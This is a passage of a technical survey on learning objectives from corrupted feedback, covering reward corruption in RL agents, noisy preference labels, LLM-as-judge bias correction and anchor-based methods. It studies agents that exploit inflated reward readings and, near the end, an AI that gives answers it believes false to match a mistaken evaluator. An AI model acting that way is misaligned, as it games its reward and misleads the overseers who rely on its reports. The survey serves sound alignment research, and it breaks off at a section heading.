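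Suppose the recorded answer to a question is right 80% of the time, and the corrupting source always gives a wrong answer. The expert may be infallible and the corruption rate 20%, or the expert may be right eight times out of nine and the rate 10%, since 0.9 × 8/9 is also 0.8. Sriraman and colleagues show that, in general, such pairs of expert and corruption rate produce exactly the same data. A learner meant to match the expert's uncorrupted behaviour therefore can't determine which expert to match.

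Knowing the exact corruption rate would not always be enough to identify θ. If exactly 10% of the survey reports were contaminated, θ could still be anywhere from 57.8% to 68.9%, because the contaminated reports might all be for A or all for B. In Sriraman and colleagues' model, the learner can undo the corruption if it knows both the rate and how the corrupting source chooses its answers.

They also find a weaker condition that works when the expert always takes the same action in a given situation. If the corruption rate is at most α and no single action receives more than a share ρ of the corrupt draws, the expert's action appears with probability at least 1 − α, and any particular wrong action with probability at most αρ. The expert's action is therefore the most common one if 1 − α is greater than αρ. This means a learner can tolerate more corruption when the errors are spread across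 different actions. With two possible actions, all the errors may land on the one wrong action, so ρ can be 1 and α must be below one half. If the errors are spread thinly enough that ρ is 0.1, α can be as high as 90%.

Identifiability also doesn't determine how much data a learner needs. With a corruption rate of 20%, only about one in 800 recorded 30-step demonstrations contains no corrupt action, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that provides no information about the later steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the data needed to learn from recordings can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the learner knows everything about the corruption. Letting the learner act and ask the expert about the situations it reaches removes this exponential growth.

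### Flipped comparisons

The threshold of one half also appears in preference data. Suppose every rater has the same probability ε of reporting the opposite of what they prefer. The reported share for A is then

Q = (1 − ε)θ + ε(1 − θ), which rearranges to Q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(θ − ½)

If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the reported majority is also the true majority. At exactly one half, Q is 50% whatever people prefer, so the reports carry no information. Above one half, the reported majority is the opposite of the true one. The reported 62% fits a flip rate of 10% with θ = 65% and a flip rate of 90% with θ = 35% equally well. Assuming ε < ½ rules out the second explanation.

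This assumption preserves the order of the two answers but not the size of the gap between them. If there are no flips, 62% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.49. If 30% of reports are flips, θ is 80% and the gap is 1.39. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that with unlimited data, training on any reward that ranks all the answers correctly gives a policy that is better on average than the starting policy. That policy may still be much worse than the best one, because a correct ranking does not determine how to weigh a likely gain against a rare disaster.

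The formula also depends on flips being equally likely in both directions. Suppose A is long and B is short, and only 40% of raters truly prefer A. Those who prefer A always say so, but 40% of those who prefer B are swayed by length and report A. The reported share for A is 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 64%, so the majority reverses even though both flip rates are below one half.

Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided errors like these are equivalent to symmetric flips at the average rate, because swapping the positions of two answers also swaps the label. This holds for a given pair if raters see it in both orders equally often and the errors favour a position. With the same numbers and a bias towards whichever answer comes first, showing the pair in both orders lowers the reported share for A to 44%, which is correctly below one half. Showing both orders does not remove a bias towards length,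 because the long answer is still long when it comes second. Nor does it remove the bias in one of their own examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality.

Even symmetric flips make learning harder in practice. At a flip rate of 40%, the majority's reported margin is a fifth of its true margin, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as much data. Nishimori and colleagues trained models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to judge which digit was larger. With the standard loss function, accuracy fell from 89.8% with clean labels to 58.3% at a flip rate of 40%. With the best of three existing loss functions known for tolerating flipped labels, it fell from 92.2% to 70.8%.

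*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment that randomly swapped up to half of the labels in real preference data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers for one model, and swapping 33% halved it for another. Under the formula above, a small gap would halve at 25%. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer did not track the gap, so a developer who monitors only one of these measures could misjudge the damage.

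### Rewards that an agent sees only from the inside

Capping the number of corrupt *states* helps an agent that learns from a reward signal surprisingly little. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt. Designers may know that some states are safe, and the remaining n states are considered risky. To make the problem easier, they also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

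Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises the reward it observes with one that takes into account that readings can be corrupt. The second agent starts with a probability for every possible world, updates these probabilities on the readings, and maximises the *true* reward it expects. They prove that in some environments with only two corrupt states, both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step.

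Suppose ten rooms have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting all of them, the agent settles in the room it thinks is best, say the one with a reading of 1.0. In one possible world, the true reward in that room is 0.1, and the true reward in the room with a reading of 0.1 is 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, and the true rewards are still spread evenly from 0.1 to 1. The agent sees the same readings as it would if every sensor worked, so it behaves the same way and gets 0.9 less than it would in the best room at every step.

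The second agent does no better because returning to a room only repeats the same reading. The proof does not depend on the agent favouring the highest reading, because whichever room it settles in is the worst room in some world that fits the readings. The theorem excludes only agents whose initial beliefs leave them without a single favourite room, and Everitt and colleagues show that such cases are rare.

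This is a worst case, and an agent with good initial beliefs about where sensors fail might do well. But it would then identify the good room mainly from those beliefs, with little help from the cap.

### Seeing each state from several places

Everitt and colleagues attribute the problem to each state being the only source of evidence about its own reward, so no other reading can contradict an inflated one from a corrupt state. They propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might hear a person describe what happens in the shower, or a supervisor might carefully evaluate a situation that the robot is not in.

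Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1, then state 2, with a dash where the agent sees nothing.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

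With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only the reward pair (1, 0), because it would make both readings wrong. Three pairs remain, since either reading alone could be false. With decoupled feedback, the two states report the same values for both rewards. If the true values were different, both states would be corrupt, which the cap rules out.

The two accounts happened to agree. If they had differed, the agent could have inferred that one state was corrupt but not which. To guarantee an answer, Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2q states, or from at least one safe state. If at most q of 2q + 1 observations are wrong, at least q + 1 are correct and so agree, and a majority vote gives the true reward. They prove that the agent can then learn the whole reward function in finite expected time. After that, the regret per step of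 the second agent above shrinks to zero.

A cap alone is enough here to identify the objective exactly, but it has to apply to viewpoints, so the distortion must depend on where the agent observes from. That is plausible for a sensor that short-circuits in the shower, but much less so for human judgement. If people everywhere overrate long answers, asking from a hundred viewpoints repeats the same mistake a hundred times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. They also note that decoupled feedback does not help without a cap, because a world where every state is corrupt in a consistent way looks the same as a world where none is.

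### Corrupt states that stand out

An agent that observes each state's reward only while in that state can still make progress if corrupt readings look out of place. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the designer can supply a distance between states that is never smaller than the difference between their true rewards. Two clean readings that differ by 5 must then come from states at least 5 apart. Corruption is *spiky* if each corrupt state violates this rule more when compared with the clean states alone than any clean state does when compared with all the states.

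The detection algorithm sorts the states from the worst violation to the mildest, marks them as corrupt one at a time, and stops when the next state has no violations with the states still unmarked. Mancuso and colleagues prove that it finds exactly the corrupt states. No explicit cap on the number of corrupt states is necessary, though the requirement that they stand out against the clean states partly serves the same purpose as a cap.

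In one test environment, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid where the reward rises from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal. Two corner cells have readings of 11, although their true reward is 6. One of these corners has neighbours with readings of 7 and 6, each one step away. A smooth reward, which here changes by at most 1 per step, must lie between 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 + 1 = 7 in that corner, so the reading of 11 is corrupt. This range is the identified set for the corner's true reward, and the algorithm replaces the corrupt reading with the lower end, 6.

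An ordinary learning agent in this grid went straight to a corrupt corner and collected an observed reward of 73 per episode but a true reward of only 48. With detection, the agent collected 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, though it took about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. Mancuso and colleagues guarantee the best possible policy only if some optimal route avoids every corrupt state. In a second grid, where corrupt cells lay on the best route, the agent still reached 64.

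The assumption that corruption is spiky suits isolated faults but misses gradual biases, such as a rater's taste for length. An extra sentence raises an answer's score only slightly, so no pair of neighbouring answers looks suspicious. An algorithm that measured distance by wording could also mistake a real difference in value for corruption. For example, one wrong digit can make a dosage instruction dangerous, so two nearly identical answers can differ enormously in true value.

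### Learning from partly corrupt comparisons

A reward model learned from comparisons combines many small pieces of evidence, so a cap on the corrupt share limits how far off the model can be. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, gave the first such guarantees for a fixed dataset. Their attacker can inspect all the comparisons and then change a share ε of them in any way, including the items being compared. In Horowitz and Manski's terms, the data are corrupted, not just contaminated.

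The method has three steps:

1. Find the reward model that best explains the most favourable 1 − ε of the comparisons, ignoring the rest.
2. Draw a region around this model that is large enough to contain the true reward.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over that region.

The first step alternates between fitting the model and dropping the comparisons that fit it worst. The guarantee depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the comparisons span the kinds of behaviour that matter. With full coverage, the bound on the gap between the chosen policy and the best one is almost proportional to the corrupt share ε. Under two weaker coverage conditions, the bound grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. Reducing the corrupt share from 4% to 1% divides the three bounds by about 4, 2 and 1.4.

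More data does not shrink these terms. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the analysis to several agents with different preferences, and their bounds show the two sources of error separately. With full coverage and m comparisons, the error for each agent is of the order of

ε^(1−o(1)) + 1/√m

where the exponent 1 − o(1) means that the first term is nearly proportional to ε. A hundred times as many comparisons cut the second term to a tenth and leave the first as it was. Under weaker coverage the first term becomes √ε. Nika and colleagues note that earlier work on related problems established proportional dependence on ε as the best that any method can achieve. The first term plays the same role as the ±λ in Horowitz and Manski's bounds.

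Coverage matters because a cap on corruption across the whole dataset can still leave a small part of it heavily corrupted. If at most 1% of all comparisons are corrupt and 2% of all comparisons concern drug doses, up to half of the dose comparisons could be corrupt, which is enough to hide which answers about doses are better. If only 1% concern doses, all of them could be corrupt.

Some recent methods keep the identified set explicitly. *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes robot controllers on human preferences and assumes that at most a share γ of the labels is corrupt. Each label rules out some candidate controllers, so a single false label could eliminate the right one. The method therefore keeps every candidate that agrees with at least a share 1 − γ of the labels. With three labels and one possible error, a candidate must agree with at least two. The right controller is always kept if the share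 of corrupt labels is no more than γ, but wrong ones may be kept too.

It also matters whether the cap is a fixed number or a share of the feedback. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an adversary who sees each correct label and can flip at most C of them over K rounds. The learner knows C but can't check a label by asking again. If C stays at 50 while K grows from a thousand to a million, the corrupt share falls from 5% to 0.005%. An error term tied to that share then shrinks toward zero, but it remains if the adversary can always flip 5% of the labels.

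Stronger assumptions can remove the lasting error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that its estimate converges to the true value even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, provided that preferences follow a linear score. The method can also identify individual flipped labels, but only where the score gap is larger than about the logarithm of the number of comparisons, n. A likely reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, an honest rater facing a gap of log n picks the worse answer only about once in n comparisons, so a reversal is probably a flip. At smaller gaps, honest mistakes are too common to be distinguished from flips with only one label per comparison.

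### Why a small corrupt share can dominate behaviour

The main objection to relying on a cap is that training samples cases unevenly. It pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, including cases where errors inflate the score.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers get a corrupt score higher than any uncorrupted one. The average error may be small, but if the model writes 100 answers and returns the one with the top score, that score has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being corrupt. With 1,000 answers, the chance is nearly 100%. In Mancuso and colleagues' first grid, only two of the 25 cells were corrupt, but the ordinary agent headed for one of them and lost a quarter of the achievable reward.

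The share of errors can also overstate the harm, which depends on where the errors fall and how the agent learns. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft by comparing possible actions, with about 25% of the comparisons flipped in each test. When only near-ties were flipped, the score fell slightly, from 262 to 258. When the flips were random, it fell to 70, but it returned to 259 when the agents also used a learned estimate of how promising each situation was.

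Cautious methods answer part of the objection. In the example with ten rooms, an agent that commits to a single room can guarantee only 0.1 per step, since any room might be corrupt. If it divides its time equally between the five rooms with the highest readings, it averages 0.46 even in the worst case, where the rooms reading 1.0 and 0.9 are both really worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar policy, which chooses at random among high-scoring options, and find that it helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The drawback is that the agent spends most of its time outside the best room even when every reading is correct.

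Mandal and colleagues' method is similarly cautious, because a policy that looks good under only some of the plausible rewards has a poor worst case. Its guarantee still requires the dataset to cover the behaviour of a good policy and the cap on the corrupt share to be correct. A designer can estimate that share from a random sample of old comparisons, but training may lead to answers that were rare or absent in the sample. A 1% cap on corruption in the old data does not limit how many of the new answers are scored wrongly.

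## Assuming that some feedback can be trusted

A cap on corruption limits how much of the feedback is wrong but does not identify which part. Designers can instead assume that something specific is right. They may trust the readings in particular states, like the safe states in Everitt and colleagues' model, or particular labels, such as comparisons an expert has checked. They may also trust a figure for how often a judge is right, or two marks on an absolute scale, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". Each of these assumptions covers only part of the data, so designers also need a reason to think that what holds for that part holds for the rest.

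### A judge with known error rates

In the survey, 62% of raters report preferring answer A to answer B. Suppose that A is the longer answer and that raters who truly prefer A report this 90% of the time. This is their *true-positive rate*, q₁. Raters who truly prefer B report B only 70% of the time, because length sways the others. This is their *true-negative rate*, q₀. Reports for A then come from two groups, those who prefer A and report it and those who prefer B but report A:

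observed share = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed share + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

which here is 0.32/0.6, or about 53%. Knowing both rates identifies θ exactly, where a cap left a range. The symmetric flips in the previous section are the special case in which the two rates are equal.

The result depends heavily on the rates. If the true-negative rate is really 0.6, θ is 0.22/0.5, or 44%, and the majority reverses. The denominator, Youden's J, measures how strongly the reports depend on the truth. It is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters who report A equally often whichever answer they prefer. The formula divides any error in the observed share by J, so an error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

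The reports can sometimes show that the assumed rates are wrong. With rates of 0.9 and 0.7, the observed share must lie between 30%, if nobody prefers A, and 90%, if everybody does. An observed share of 25% would refute those rates, but 62% fits both pairs of rates above, so it can't show which pair is correct.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Without the correction, and with the same two rates, a system that is right 20% of the time appears to be right 42% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 87% of the time. The uncorrected figure overstates accuracy below 75%, understates it above 75%, and shrinks every difference between systems to 60% of its true size.

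### Estimating the rates from a small labelled set

Researchers rarely know a judge's error rates, so they estimate them from a *calibration set* of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues simulated this procedure 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. At almost every level, a 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected share of answers the judge marked correct hardly ever contained the true accuracy. The interval around the corrected share, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated error rates, contained it about 95% of the time.

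A judge can mark as many answers as needed, so the number of human labels usually limits precision. Lee and colleagues estimate that one of their examples needs about 200 human labels for an interval narrower than 10 points. That example is easy because the judge passes 30% of answers, exactly the share it would pass if every answer were wrong, so the estimated share of correct answers is zero and the interval can't extend below it. For the survey, with 200 calibration labels split equally between the two true answers, their variance formula gives an interval from about 45% to 62%. That range includes 50%, so it doesn't show which answer most people prefer.

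Settling it would take about 1,400 calibration labels, but about 860 trusted labels would be enough if the researchers used them to measure θ directly and ignored the judge's reports. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge whose two rates are equal is worth using only if both are at least 85%, and the threshold is higher when θ is far from one half.

They also tested seven language models as judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. None was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a different benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

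The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration, it moved the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the rates in the votes, although the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. This test treats the users' votes as the truth, so if users and the judge both favour long responses, calibrating the judge against the votes leaves that bias in place.

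A judge may make different mistakes on different models' answers, so estimating its error rates once and reusing them for every new model would save labels but could bias the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using Mistral Large as the judge. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. The judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

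Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the difference between models is compatible with zero. That check would have detected the error in biology but missed the one in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

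One weakness of the check is that J combines the two rates. A judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 has the same J as one with rates of 0.8 and 0.8, but an observed 62% corrects to 53% for the first and 70% for the second. Comparing the rates separately avoids this problem. Either comparison requires human labels for every model, which reduces the saving from sharing.

### Correcting by the average gap

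*Prediction-powered inference* uses trusted labels without estimating error rates. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 62% of them. People then label a random 200 of those answers. The judge passed 64% of these 200 and the people passed 55%, which is 9 points lower. Subtracting 9 points from the judge's overall 62% gives an estimate of 53% for all 10,000 answers.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the gap in a random sample matches, on average, the gap in the whole set. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded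 the true value.

The two corrections require different things to stay the same between the calibration set and the new answers. In the example below, the judge's rates are 0.9 and 0.7 in both sets, but 50% of the calibration answers are correct and 90% of the new ones are. The last column shows each method's estimate for the new answers with unlimited data.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate |
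|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected share | Nothing, but its errors must cancel out | 84% |
| Human labels alone | Share of correct answers | 50% |
| Prediction-powered correction | Average gap between human and judge labels | 74% |
| Weighting each verdict by how often it was right | Reliability of a "correct" and of an "incorrect" verdict | 65% |
| Error-rate correction | True-positive and true-negative rates | 90% |

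Lee and colleagues use this kind of shift to argue for the error-rate correction. They assume that the judge's rates stay fixed, which is plausible when only the proportion of correct answers changes. Fiedler's results show that this is much less plausible when the answers come from a different model or are harder to judge. A gap measured on a random sample of the new answers is then safer.

### Training on mostly cheap labels

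*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training on preferences. Training adjusts a model in small steps, and each batch of labels implies a direction for the next step, called a gradient. Earlier methods take the gradient from the cheap labels and add the average difference between the trusted and cheap gradients on examples that have both labels. The resulting steps are right on average but noisy when trusted labels are scarce. *ABC-Align* proves that, however many cheap labels are added, the variance can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of trusted labels and S depends on how closely the two kinds of gradient vary together.

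ABC-Align applies only a share a of the correction, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. If B is the size of the bias in the cheap gradient and cheap labels are plentiful, the best share is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

When the squared bias equals the variance floor, the method makes half the correction. As trusted labels accumulate, S/n shrinks and a approaches 1. The trusted labels therefore determine the objective in the long run, and the method relies on the untrusted ones only while trusted labels are scarce. In practice, it has to estimate the best share during training from the same scarce trusted labels.

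The main experiment trained reward models on about 78,000 human comparisons, with most of the human labels replaced by cheap ones. With 1% of the labels trusted and 20% of the cheap labels flipped at random, ABC-Align predicted held-out preferences with 77% accuracy. The earlier prediction-powered method reached 70%, and training on the trusted labels alone reached 64%.

Random flips are a mild form of corruption because they leave the majority preference intact. In a second test, 5% of the labels were trusted and the rest came from other reward models, which disagreed with people mostly about style, such as length and formatting. The table gives accuracy on held-out human preferences.

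| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Earlier prediction-powered method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

When the cheap labels are poor enough, pooling all the labels does worse than using only the trusted ones. The two corrected methods never do worse than using only the trusted labels. In the last row, ABC-Align gains 5 points from an untrained model's labels, even though these should contain no information about preferences. At least part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than better use of the cheap labels, perhaps a stabilising effect on training.

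ABC-Align was also more accurate than the earlier method (72% against 69%) when Frankel and colleagues trained a language model directly on preferences with 5% trusted labels. In a mathematics experiment, where an automatic check of the answer served as the trusted label, it led by 1.5 to 2 points.

In all of these experiments, the trusted examples came from the same shuffled pool as the others, so by design the gap between trusted and cheap labels was similar across both groups. The reward models also scored 2.2 to 3.9 points higher than the earlier method on benchmarks from outside that pool. This is encouraging, but it does not test what happens when the cheap labels are biased differently outside the trusted sample.

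### Fixing the level and spread of a reward

Anchors can also resolve ambiguities that remain when every comparison is honest. The Bradley-Terry model assumes equal noise for all answers, but people agree about some answers and disagree sharply about others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the value that raters place on an answer follows a normal distribution. Each answer has its own mean r and spread s, and

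P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. As in the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same number to every mean changes no prediction. Here, neither does multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number, so unlimited comparisons can't determine the means and spreads.

Fang and colleagues prove that two absolute thresholds are enough to fix both. Raters also consider answers one at a time and report whether each reaches a lower threshold τ₁, such as "acceptable", and a higher one τ₂, such as "excellent". Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of raters who say yes. Since each z is (r − τ)/s for its threshold, there are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

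s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 69% of raters find an answer acceptable and 31% find it excellent, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the answer has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1. If 98% find another answer acceptable and 2% find it excellent, its mean is also 0.5 but its spread is only about 0.25. Raters comparing the two would split evenly, although nearly a third of them find the first answer unacceptable and only 2% find the second unacceptable.

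A single threshold would not be enough, even with unlimited comparisons, because doubling every answer's distance from that threshold, along with every spread, would leave all the reports unchanged.

The choice of 0 and 1 is a harmless convention. The results depend on the assumptions that values follow a normal distribution and that the thresholds mean the same thing for every answer. A third threshold would partly test these assumptions, because the first two are enough to predict how many raters should say that an answer reaches it. But if raters count length towards "acceptable", all the thresholds and the recovered means will share that bias.

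Many comparisons can't make up for a shortage of anchored answers, because the smaller of the two datasets determines how fast the error shrinks in Fang and colleagues' error bound. In their simulation, where the true values were known, the model recovered both means and spreads.

The evidence from real preference data is harder to interpret, because the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, but only from 57.7% to 58.2% on another, PPE. DeepSeek's labels reflect its knowledge of which answers are good, so the gain on RewardBench may come as much from that knowledge as from identification.

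### When most of the data are corrupt

Majority votes fail once half the reports are corrupt. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) give the example of a dataset whose corrupt half has the same distribution as the real half, except that its mean is far away. Nothing in the data shows which half is real. They prove that corruption often causes no worse than this kind of ambiguity. If the real data are not too spread out, a learner can produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, even when most of the data are corrupted in arbitrary ways.

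Suppose that real data make up a fifth of the total. A candidate for their mean is plausible only if about a fifth of the data cluster around it in the way that real data would. An adversary can create false clusters, but each uses up a fifth of the data, and clusters that are far apart share hardly any points, so there can be only about five such clusters, including the real one.

In Charikar and colleagues' *semi-verified* model, the learner also has a few points known to be real. The number of these trusted points needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to log m, because the chance that a given wrong candidate survives the comparison falls exponentially with the number of trusted points. Squaring the number of candidates therefore only doubles the number of trusted points needed.

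With behaviour alone, one certain fact about what a person wants excluded only the rewards that contradicted it. A few such facts are much more useful here because the assumption about spread has already reduced the possibilities to a short list. If raters fell into five groups with different tastes, for instance, a few expert comparisons might show which group's taste matches the intended objective, as long as they covered answers on which the groups disagree.

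The best candidate on a short list may still be some way from the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study normally distributed real data with a spread of 1 in every direction, making up a share α of the total. They prove that guaranteeing an error of at most ε requires a list whose length L satisfies

log L ≈ log²(1/α) / ε²

up to a constant factor, and that such a list is always possible. The number of trusted points that is enough to choose from it grows as (log L)/ε², so halving the error multiplies that number by 16. Still, it does not depend on how many dimensions the data have. Estimating the mean from trusted points alone takes more of them with every added dimension, so a large untrusted dataset can be valuable even when most of it is wrong.

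### Perfect feedback in training and honesty elsewhere

The most that feedback can offer is that every label in training is correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even this may not determine the objective outside training. They study *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. An AI system may know things that its developers can't observe, and they want to train it to report what it believes when they ask.

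In Friedl and colleagues' model of training, an agent answers a question, and an evaluator, who may not be able to see the true answer, forms a best guess. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An *honest* agent gives the answer it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe. A *robustly capable* agent earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration.

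In their main example, an agent learns from an engineer's verdicts to predict whether computer code is correct. The engineer judges ordinary code correctly but misses subtle failures in code written to deceive.

Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer approves 70% of programs with a certain hidden bug, and the agent can spot the bug. Answering "correct" matches the verdict 70% of the time and answering "incorrect" only 30%, so the agent gets more reward by giving an answer it believes to be false.

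If the engineer instead misses a random 20% of bugs of every kind, the honest answer matches the verdict 80% of the time, so answering honestly remains the best policy. For yes-or-no questions, this holds as long as the error rate is below one half, as it was for flipped comparisons, but the rate must be below one half for each recognisable type of bug separately.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but makes some in other situations. If the training method is also *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has three steps:

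1. Consider two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.
2. In training the verdict is always true, so both goals recommend the same answers. An agent with either goal earns the highest possible reward.
3. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and the two goals recommend different answers. Nothing in training has excluded the agent with the second goal.

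Both goals would fit even unlimited data of the kind seen in training, so they are observationally equivalent. They resemble Cohen and colleagues' two hypotheses about the number on the box and the number that reaches the camera.

Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A method that trains an agent until it reaches some level of skill is not indifferent between a skilled agent and an unskilled one, but it can be indifferent between two agents that both reach that level.

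The result depends largely on this condition, because if the simulator is among the agents that training may produce, training can't guarantee an honest one. The theorem shows that perfect feedback does not remove the simulator from that set, but not how likely the simulator is to emerge. Friedl and colleagues' abstract states the result more broadly, as ruling out any guarantee from feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But the formal theorem does not cover a method that reliably favours honest agents over simulators that score equally well.

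Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, but it is hard to know which they would favour here. For an agent that already represents whether a program works, reporting that may be simpler than also modelling the engineer. But a system trained on human writing has had much practice at predicting what people would say. Developers could try to influence which solution the agent learns by examining its internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from such methods. That feedback would be a new channel, and it would need its own anchor to show that the developers are reading the agent's beliefs correctly.

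Correct feedback is still useful. If the evaluator always knows the truth, an agent's best policy is to give the answer it considers most probable, which is honest even when it is wrong. The difficulty starts when the evaluator doesn't know the truth. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

### When developers can test whether an anchor carries over

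Every anchor in this section depends on something staying the same in cases nobody has checked. A judge must keep the same error rates or average gap, a scale's thresholds must keep the same meaning, and an honest agent must keep the goal it learned in training.

If developers can check any case they choose, they can draw a random sample of, say, 200 answers from the set they care about. What they learn from checking those answers applies to the whole set, apart from sampling error. It isn't guaranteed to apply to other sets, so developers would have to keep drawing new samples as training changes the model's answers.

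Small samples can also miss changes that matter. A fall in the true-negative rate from 0.7 to 0.6 would reverse the majority in the survey. With 100 relevant labels before the change and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

The problem is worse if developers choose anchors because they are easy to check. An engineer can confidently label short programs, but success on those shows little about how the judge or the agent handles programs that the engineer can't follow. Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, when a program crashes or a better instrument becomes available. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Developers could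 record an agent's answers now and score them once the facts are known.

An honest agent and a simulator of today's engineer would then give different answers on any program where the engineer was wrong. Developers could reject the simulator or train on the corrected labels. But an agent that simulates the improved evaluation would still pass, and it would differ from an honest agent only on questions the improved evaluation also gets wrong.

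## Assuming known links between feedback channels

When designers have no feedback they trust, several untrusted channels may together identify an objective that none identifies alone, if the designers know how the channels' reports are related. Everitt and colleagues' decoupled feedback relies on such a link, because a vote among reports from different viewpoints works only if the corruption depends on where the agent observes from. Other links concern whether raters make the same mistakes, how the question is put to them, what they can see, and how their choices depend on their preferences.

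### Raters with independent errors

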